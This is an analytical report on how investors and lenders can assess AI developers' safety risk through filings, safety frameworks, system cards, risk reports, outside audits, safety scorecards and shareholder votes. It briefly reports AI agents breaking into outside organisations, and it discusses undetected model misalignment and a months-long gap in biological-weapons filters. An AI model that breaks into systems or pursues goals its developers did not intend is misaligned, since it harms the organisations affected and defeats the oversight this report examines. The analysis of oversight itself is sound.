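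One argument against relying on securities filings is that their test of materiality is financial, so a developer can leave out harm that never costs it money. The filings also leave out companies whose shares do not trade publicly. OpenAI submitted its draft filing in confidence, so the public still cannot read its risk factors, although millions of people use its models. A prospectus also describes a company on a single date, so it can become outdated as developers release new models every few months.

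Fear of lawsuits also leads lawyers to include every danger they can think of and avoid ranking them, so a reader of Anthropic's 93 pages has to work out whether model sabotage worries the company more than a shortage of chips. In a statement written for the public, a developer could rank its worst scenarios, give a range of probabilities for each, and explain which safeguards would have to fail.

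However, securities law lets investors punish false statements, and a new public document might come with no such penalty. A developer could use the document as marketing if there were no penalty and nobody outside the company checked it. The document might also repeat much of what developers already publish in their safety frameworks and system cards.

A separate document would also be subject to securities law. The investors in *Basic v. Levinson* sued over public denials of a merger, not over a prospectus, and shareholders could bring the same kind of claim against a listed developer that misled the public about its safety tests. The developer's lawyers would want to edit the separate document too. A government that wanted franker statements could offer some legal protection for honest estimates that prove wrong, as Congress did in 1995 for listed companies' forecasts. It would then have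 to decide who checks whether the estimates are honest, since the developer holds most of the evidence.

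## Safety reports, audits and independent scorecards as evidence for investors

Analysts can find more technical detail in the safety documents that AI developers publish than in a prospectus or other securities filing. But the developers write most of these documents, decide what to leave out, and can change the standards they measure themselves against.

### Four kinds of safety document

| Document | What it contains | Who checks it |
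|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the thresholds it watches, and what it does when a model crosses one | Mostly the developer's own staff and board |
| System card | One model's capabilities, safety test results and safeguards, published with the model | The developer, with outside testers for some of the results |
| Risk report | The developer's view of the danger from all its models together, and whether the benefits justify it | The developer, and sometimes an outside reviewer |
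| Incident report | A safety failure or a case of misuse, and the response to it | Often nobody before publication |

A false statement in any of the four can carry liability, though less than in a prospectus. None of them is normally part of a registration statement, so investors would usually have to sue under Rule 10b-5, as they would over an annual report. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from advanced models, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

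SB 53 also penalises a large developer that breaks the framework it publishes under the law, but this may not be the framework that investors have heard of. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the policy is voluntary and that a separate document covers compliance with SB 53. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls the compliance document weaker and says it contains nothing binding on models that Anthropic uses only internally. An analyst therefore has to check which of the two documents contains a promise before assuming that California can enforce it.

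### Reading the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November 2026, ten days before the company's shares began trading. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns automated AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is probably responsible for doubling the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely.

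In the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors in an amended S-1 that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the filing assesses the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. An analyst who read only the system card would have missed the change.

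In August, Anthropic had reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. Zinner reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures, which is close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

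METR wrote that review as part of a broader 11-week study, which estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That range extends from well below the threshold to well above it.

Yet METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, so crossing the threshold does not mean that a disaster is likely. It is better evidence of future costs, because Anthropic plans ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development at that threshold.

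Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out more fully the company's view of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic grades its main claims in words, judging it "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that widely affects their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

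An analyst who turns these words into a probability has to invent the numbers. One might read "very unlikely" as 1% and "somewhat likely" as 70%, which leaves a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm. Another might choose 10% and 50%, which leaves 5%. If these were yearly chances of default, the first would be close to S&P's historical default rate for BB+ and the second would be higher than its rate for B. Both figures could be too high, because a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic. Neither estimates what the harm would cost Anthropic.

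### What incident reports can and can't measure

The same risk report contains more concrete evidence about safeguards. Anthropic found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not worked for 11 months on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the gap affected about 50,000 contractors and almost 133 million exchanges.

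Another Anthropic model searched those exchanges for the company and flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Reviewers read the remaining 62 and found no clearly malicious use, though a few could have served both good and bad purposes.

If the model doing the search missed nothing important, this is good evidence that the gap did little harm, but it is not much help in judging the next gap. Anthropic itself concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about. It raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but not negligible", so an analyst can see that the assessed risk rose but not by how much.

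Anthropic also publishes reports on outsiders' misuse of its models. The September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm over about nine months. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* reports that Anthropic described the cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. An analyst therefore cannot calculate a rate of misuse from them. If the next report contained twice as many cases, the company might just have chosen to describe more.

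### How much a company can change its own commitments

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. An investor could treat this as a rough rule for predicting delays, because under it Anthropic would stop if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

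Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence.

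The company still commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither commitment would apply in a close race between developers that distrust one another's safeguards.

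Four more versions followed in the next four and a half months.

| Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer definition of the automated research threshold; explicit freedom to pause at any time |
| 3.2, 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
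| 3.4, 8 July | New definition of the automated research threshold; unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts public reports |

Only some of the updates weakened the policy. The April change gave the trust a power it had lacked, and the July rule on redactions helps outside readers. But the July change to the research threshold shows how much a definition can matter. Suppose AI made research three times as fast as it would otherwise have been, while other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic clarified that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue unchanged.

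Anthropic can change its safety policy without giving investors advance notice or a vote, whereas a bank would not let a borrower redefine its own debt limit during a loan. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

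Some people had treated the earlier policy as firmer than that. In a LessWrong discussion of the rewrite, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one critic recalls that nearly all the Anthropic employees he spoke to about the earlier policy called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

Fixed rules can also work badly when the science is young. Anthropic's first policy required a full set of tests every three months. The company found that staff were rushing to meet the deadline when they could have been improving the tests, so it extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). A developer that could never revise such a rule might spend money on tests that no longer measured anything useful.

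The rewritten policy also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic says missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it but does not treat the goals as hard commitments, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Investors can count the goals met on time, but Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

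Anthropic has still slowed down under its weaker commitments. On 30 November 2026, when it announced the delay to its next model, it also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The next pause is hard for investors to predict, because Anthropic's managers can decide on one for reasons that are not in the policy, or decide against one that the 2025 version would have required.

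### Disclosures that are becoming compulsory

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Several governments have since brought rules into force or are about to, but much of what developers must disclose goes only to regulators.

| Rules | What becomes public | What only regulators see |
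|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new advanced model that summarises its catastrophic risks and any outside evaluation | Reports of critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of the risk from models used inside the company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents, due within 72 hours |
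| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where publication helps to reduce the risk | Full frameworks and model reports for developers that follow the EU's code of practice, and reports of serious incidents |

California's summaries of internal use would be particularly valuable to investors. METR found that much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from unreleased models, and these models have no system cards. The state's Office of Emergency Services may therefore know more about the most capable models than Anthropic's shareholders do.

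A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. An investor could therefore buy a developer's shares months after a serious incident without learning of it, unless the press reported it or securities law required the company to disclose it.

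The penalties in the two states are small for the largest developers. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic took in $33.25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so the maximum fine based on that year's revenue would be at least $1 billion, which is large enough for an analyst to include in a forecast.

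None of these three sets of rules requires a full yearly audit of a developer's safety. Illinois' SB 315 does require annual audits, starting in 2028. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise, but investors could not count on a government to enforce it.

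### Independent scorecards

Outside organisations also grade developers on safety or openness, mostly by reading what the developers publish. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, released its latest *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven experts then graded the companies in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas.

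| Developer | Overall (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
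| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The safety ranking is very different from the credit ratings. Anthropic ranks first but has a junk rating from KBRA. xAI gets a failing grade, but its parent, SpaceX, is rated investment grade because of its rocket and satellite businesses.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins by AI agents that became public that summer. It also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so an investor cannot tell whether all seven gave Anthropic about a C+ or disagreed widely. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised. A company could do both without making its models safer.

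The written findings are more useful than the letter grades. Several bear on S&P's question of whether a company's AI governance has real authority. The institute recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI that links a breached threshold to a release decision. A credit analyst could raise each of these findings with management.

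SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the quality of a developer's risk management. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These scores predate Anthropic's rewrite and most current models. SaferAI assesses how developers identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings for safety frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

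Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index checks whether companies disclose 100 kinds of information about their models, from training data to use after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 41 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. A company can earn points for fully describing a weak safeguard, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are the safest. But analysts can take a low score as a warning that the other two scorecards have little evidence behind them.

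### Whether investors use this evidence

Some analysts read developers' safety documents. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, risk reports and containment controls before its share sale. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he advised investors to look in the S-1 for material safety incidents and for details of governance, testing and monitoring. He also advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could delay products. Sustainalytics also gave Anthropic credit for the policy in its ESG rating of the company.

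But when the interviewer asked Rolfes what Anthropic was worth, he discussed revenue, customer retention, cash flow and gross margin, which he thought had to rise from 44% to 70%. He did not subtract anything for the risk of a safety failure or add anything for Anthropic's safeguards.

There is no public evidence that a lender, rating agency or large fund has changed an interest rate, a rating or a valuation because of any of the three scorecards. Neither the reported terms of Anthropic's bank loan nor KBRA's reported reasons for its rating mention the scorecards. Investors may use them privately, but they would have trouble putting a monetary value on the difference between OpenAI's 2.28 and Anthropic's 2.66. Scorecards could still affect a developer's revenue if corporate customers consulted them before choosing a supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026)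 cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

### What lenders would need from a safety audit

Lenders rely on audited accounts partly because the borrower cannot choose the accounting rules or hide its bank balance from the auditor. METR's work at Anthropic is among the closest equivalents to a financial audit in AI safety, but it differs in several ways.

| | Financial audit of a US listed company | METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic |
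|---|---|---|
| Standards | Accounting and auditing rules that the company cannot change | Thresholds that Anthropic defines and can revise |
| Independence | Auditors may not own the company's shares or sell it many other services, and a public board inspects their work | METR forms its own conclusions, with no equivalent inspector |
| Access | The auditor can ask for any relevant record and must report if the company refuses | Ranged from one internal report to extensive private data and staff interviews |
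| Publication | The company must publish the auditor's opinion | Anthropic could redact private information, and could veto one of the reviews |
| Liability | Investors can sue an auditor over a careless opinion in a prospectus | No comparable duty to investors |

Anthropic could veto publication of a short review of its risk report's misalignment section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions before publication. They expect different terms in future. A lender would still want the veto removed, because reviewers may soften a report if they know the company can block it, and readers never see the reports that a company blocks.

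Redaction mattered much more in the longer study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

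Financial auditors also have to inform lenders without revealing a company's secrets. They see its confidential contracts but publish only an opinion, which lenders accept because they trust the auditing standards and can sue the auditor. AI safety auditors could protect secrets in the same way, but their opinions would be of little use to lenders without comparable standards and penalties.

Anthropic's policy includes some elements of an audit. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive the full risk report apart from legally required redactions. But a full review is automatic only if the report covers a model that Anthropic says has crossed the automated research threshold and an Anthropic officer, the board or the trust considers the public version significantly redacted. Because Anthropic based its November decision on future models, it is unclear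 whether the next report will meet those conditions. If it does not, Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trust requests one, and that review can be private or cover only some sections. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

An audit of procedures could still be useful, even though it could not give lenders a reliable probability of catastrophe. An auditor who regularly tested the biological weapons filters on every platform might have found the 11-month gap much earlier. Auditors could also confirm that a developer had reported its incidents, that staff could not switch off safeguards by accident, and that somebody with the power to stop a release had read the test results.

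Lenders could use such an audit without knowing the probability. If Anthropic's banks charged an extra 0.5 percentage points after an auditor found a serious failure of safeguards, the company would pay $75 million more in interest each year on a fully drawn $15 billion loan, which is 75 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

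## What investors say, ask for and vote for

Shareholders who want to know more about an AI developer's safeguards can write to the company, put a proposal to a vote, or sell their shares. Many professional investors say in polls that they worry about AI safety, but far fewer vote for proposals about AI.

### What surveys find

Just Capital, a US nonprofit that studies what people expect of companies, surveyed 101 institutional investors in late April 2026. About half were portfolio managers or directors, and the rest were analysts or did related work. The investors rated their concern about several AI issues from 1 to 10. The table shows the share who rated each issue 8 or higher, as reported in Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026).

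| Issue | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 50% | 62% |
| Social stability | 38% | 55% |
| Environmental harm | 40% | 35% |
| Competition and growth | 18% | 20% |

Just Capital (2025) also found 62% for safety in autumn 2025. Just Capital links the rise since January to several events, including Anthropic's decision in April not to make its Mythos model generally available. But the samples are too small to be sure that opinion changed. If opinion had not changed and both samples had 100 people, a gap of 12 points or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

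"Safety" in this survey covers much more than catastrophe. Investors ranked misinformation and malicious use as the most threatening safety risks, and ranked loss of control lower. The 62% could therefore include people who worry about fake videos as well as people who fear that AI will escape human control. The survey also took place before the public learned that AI agents had broken into outside organisations.

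Some respondents may have described what companies ought to do, not what they would reward as investors. When asked for their top three uses of the profits from AI, 67% chose reinvesting in the workforce and 46% chose returns to shareholders. Fifty-six percent thought companies should spend more than 5% of their AI investment on safety, excluding infrastructure. Yet 76% expected AI to be good for society within five years, down from the 94% that Just Capital (2026) found in January.

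Just Capital asked investors to compare AI issues only with one another. When Institutional Investor asked 375 people in asset management about the greatest risks to their industry over the next decade, more than 70% named geopolitical uncertainty. Technology issues, including cyberattacks and disruption from AI, had ranked first a year earlier.

Other surveys focus on whether AI will make money. BCG's *2026 Global Investor Survey* (2026) covered 544 investors, who tended to think the market was too optimistic about AI. Of those surveyed, 77% deliberately evaluate the AI strategies of companies they invest in, and 57% think companies report appropriately on their AI plans.

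None of these results links investors' answers to their portfolios, so they don't show whether worried investors own fewer AI shares. In the *2026 CIO Sentiment survey* (2026), the investment chiefs of large funds ranked power and grid infrastructure first among AI investments, followed by data centres and chips, ahead of software and venture capital. The owner of a power station is unlikely to be liable for what a model does, but the power station could still lose value if governments stopped developers from training new models.

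An investor who is concerned about safety may still hold a developer's shares. Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a 5% chance of ruin within five years and otherwise expects the shares to double. The expected gain is 90%, so the investor could reasonably buy them.

### What large investors ask for in writing

In June 2026, the French asset manager Amundi published its expectations for responsible AI in *The Social Dimensions of Responsible AI Deployment*. The paper covers AI from the mining of minerals for chips to the use of finished models. Amundi asks companies to show that they keep their AI under human oversight, continue to monitor it after release, and ensure that anyone it harms can obtain a remedy.

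Amundi names safety, misuse and "dual use" as risks for developers. Dual use means that a civilian technology can also serve military or criminal purposes. Amundi warns that poor documentation makes these risks harder for customers and investors to judge. It also cites an OECD analysis of updates from 143 AI providers, in which over 60% of the updates could have increased systemic risk and just under 5% focused on improving safety and security. An investor who reads only the safety report for a model's first release could therefore miss later changes.

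Amundi argues that companies using AI account for more of a portfolio's social risk than the developers do. A fund might own shares in a handful of developers but in hundreds of banks, insurers and retailers that use their models. The argument makes sense for harms such as unfair loan decisions, which each company can cause separately. It is less convincing for a flaw in one widely used model, because that flaw could affect hundreds of companies at once.

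The paper deliberately leaves out AI's systemic risks to democratic institutions, reliable information and geopolitical stability, though Amundi calls them material. It mainly covers work, discrimination, child safety, data labelling and the communities around data centres.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, wrote in a 2023 statement of its views on responsible AI that the technology would bring great opportunities but also severe and uncharted risks. It asked boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to manage its risks and explain how they use it. It did not set a level of risk at which it would sell a developer's shares.

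Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that Norway's fund also backed a more specific request, a campaign to make Alphabet explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The investors behind the campaign manage $1.15 trillion. The request covers misuse by customers, which is one kind of AI safety risk, but not the possibility that a model acts against its developer's wishes.

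### Shareholder proposals on AI

SEC Rule 14a-8 lets shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough put a proposal on a US company's ballot. Most proposals are requests for a report, and the board can usually ignore even a majority vote in favour.

The table covers the main AI proposals with published results. The 2026 figures come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and Microsoft's 2025 totals come from the company. The last column shows estimated support excluding controlling shareholders' votes.

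| Company and year | What shareholders asked for | Votes in favour | Without controlling holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, 2024 | All AI proposals, average | 21.4% | Not published |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 36.2% | No controlling holder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 13.4% | No controlling holder |
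| Microsoft, 2025 | Review of checks on customers who misuse AI and cloud services | 26.3% | No controlling holder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on data centres in countries with serious human rights concerns | 27.5% | No controlling holder |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | No controlling holder |
| Amazon, 2025 | Report on climate goals and data centres | 20.1% | No controlling holder |
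| Amazon, 2026 | Report on climate goals and data centres | 18.4% | No controlling holder |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used in AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% |
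| Meta, 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | At least 26% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on climate goals and data centres | 6.9% | At least 17% |

None of these proposals covered loss of control or help with biological weapons. The closest to AI safety is the Microsoft proposal on misuse by customers. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, the shareholders who filed it asked whether the company's checks could prevent, identify and address uses of its AI and cloud services that violate human rights or international humanitarian law.

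Its sponsors filed it again for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026, representing more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million the year before. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says the sponsors are particularly concerned about military customers. The ballot also includes proposals on climate reporting, data operations in conflict regions, and separating the roles of chair and chief executive. Microsoft's board opposes all four, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

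At Alphabet and Meta, the official percentages understate outside support because the founders hold shares with ten votes each. The data proposal at Alphabet received 1.51 billion of 12.37 billion votes. If holders of the ten-vote shares cast all 8.36 billion of their votes against it, other shareholders cast about 4.01 billion, and nearly 38% of those were in favour. This is an estimate because Alphabet does not publish results by type of share. Meta's founder has 60.8% of the votes. If he opposed the data proposal at Meta, other shareholders cast at most 39.2% of the total, so the 10.2% in favour was at least 26% of their votes.

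By these estimates, none of the AI proposals at the two companies would have passed even without the founders' votes. By the same method, about 96% of Alphabet's outside votes supported giving every share one vote. Alphabet's outside shareholders were willing to oppose management, but most did not think these AI proposals were worth supporting.

### Why support is low

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Much of the 2026 drop probably occurred because the proposals on the ballot changed. Support for the data proposal barely changed at Alphabet or Meta between 2025 and 2026, but new proposals with almost no support, such as one on water at Alphabet, lowered the average.

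That explanation does not work for Microsoft, where support for the data proposal fell by almost two-thirds in a year. PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation* show that shareholders voted on nearly the same wording both times. Large fund managers may have become less willing to support such proposals, proxy advisers may have changed their recommendations, or Microsoft may have persuaded investors that it already discloses enough. The vote totals do not show which mattered most.

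Proxy advisers sell their recommendations, so there is no complete public list of what ISS and Glass Lewis advised on these votes. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that voting results across US companies differed sharply depending on ISS's recommendation. ISS may have changed investors' minds, or it may favour proposals that they would support anyway. Glass Lewis thinks investors hesitate to overrule a board on AI unless the proposal's sponsor identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It also suggests that some investors voted against the audit committee proposal because such committees already have too much to do.

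Boards usually reply that they already do what the proposal requests. Alphabet told shareholders that its existing rules provided comprehensive oversight of AI data and that its AI Principles reduced the risk of misinformation. It opposed the audit committee proposal by citing the board's technical knowledge and a Risk and Compliance Committee created in October 2025, which met once before the end of the year. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta and Alphabet all opposed the climate proposals, saying they already publish the relevant information. Such replies give shareholders little evidence that the existing policies work.

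Shareholders may soon have fewer chances to vote. In 2025 Amazon asked the SEC's staff to let it leave twelve shareholder proposals off its ballot. The staff agreed in five cases, sponsors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. The staff stopped judging most such requests for the 2026 season, and none of the seven proposals Amazon objected to reached the ballot. Across US companies, shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

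The SEC has since proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has agreed to let shareholders keep making proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). If the rule is repealed, shareholders at companies that make no such promise could lose their main way of getting a safety question onto the ballot.

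Some investors worry more about AI losing money than about it causing harm. In December 2026, SOC Investment Group (2026) published a proposal for Amazon's next annual meeting, asking for a report on what the company earns from its data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI developers. Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026, and over the past 12 months it spent $42 billion more cash than it brought in. The report could show shareholders how much Amazon depends on Anthropic's success, but it would not cover Anthropic's safeguards.

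### How much power outsiders have at Anthropic

Outside shareholders have no realistic way to replace Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four, and the founders effectively choose the other three, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The founders can also use their special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote, to defeat an ordinary shareholder proposal that everyone else supports.

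Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's board could therefore more easily defend a precaution that costs shareholders more than it saves them, like the $10 billion one in the earlier example, than an ordinary company's board could.

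The public cannot enforce this duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over the balance that directors strike. At a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A pension fund could easily own that many, but a patient harmed in a cyberattack on a hospital would have to rely on other laws.

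This structure can be read as protecting safety decisions from the stock market. If Anthropic delayed a model and its shares fell, investors could not vote in directors who would release it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back Mythos for several months. He added that the company believed it was ahead of its competitors at the time. It is harder to predict whether the structure would support a delay that let a rival overtake Anthropic.

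The other reading is that the people in control answer to almost nobody. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trustees choose their own successors. If the trust and the founders agreed to release a dangerous model, outside shareholders could complain, sell or sue, but could not vote to stop the release.

The founders can also remove the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders with voting rights approve. Any one founder can therefore block the removal. The shareholder vote may offer less protection, because the founders' special share could supply the majority by itself if it counts in that vote. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over safety the founders and employees could join forces against the trustees. The trustees might also give way simply because they know the founders could remove the trust.

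Employees have a lot of money at stake in such a dispute. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, or about $44 million each on average. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, the average employee would lose $4.4 million on paper. Many joined the company because they cared about safety, so they might accept the loss. But the listing has made it much easier for them to see how much a safety delay reduces the value of their shares.

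Some investors regard this structure as a business risk. Axios suggested that the public benefit status could lead some to value the shares less. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes gave its governance 8.0 out of 10, but said the score could fall to 5.5 depending on what the company disclosed about founder control and the trust. Governance made up 20% of his total score, so the lower figure would have reduced Anthropic's overall score from 8.2 to 7.7, still far above OpenAI's 4.8.

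### SpaceX and OpenAI

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of company | Listed public benefit corporation | Listed ordinary corporation | Private public benefit corporation |
| Who controls the board | A trust and the founders | Elon Musk, with about 85% of the votes | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation |
| Main check on a risky release | Directors appointed by the trust | Directors whom Musk can outvote as a shareholder | The foundation's safety committee |

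SpaceX has no separate trust that chooses directors to protect a public purpose. Musk's control could let him make a costly safety decision despite impatient investors, but only if he wanted to.

OpenAI has the most explicit rule for safety decisions. When it reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security matters. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can stop a release. But the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors when the arrangement began, so the foundation may not provide much independent scrutiny. Future shareholders will have little say over the board if OpenAI keeps this structure when it goes public.

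### Funds that hold, question or exclude AI companies

Sustainable funds bought technology shares for years because the shares earned good returns and the companies seemed to pollute little. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) describes how this reasoning has weakened as data centres have used more electricity and the public has begun to worry about jobs, social media and control of AI. Fund managers now disagree about whether to own AI companies, and which ones.

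The clearest investment decision based on safety came in 2024, when the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation together bought 250,000 Anthropic shares for $7.5 million because they thought its mission matched their own. Ellmen cites a report that the shares have since risen 50-fold, which would make them worth about $375 million. No prominent fund appears to have divested from or excluded an AI developer because its models might cause a catastrophe.

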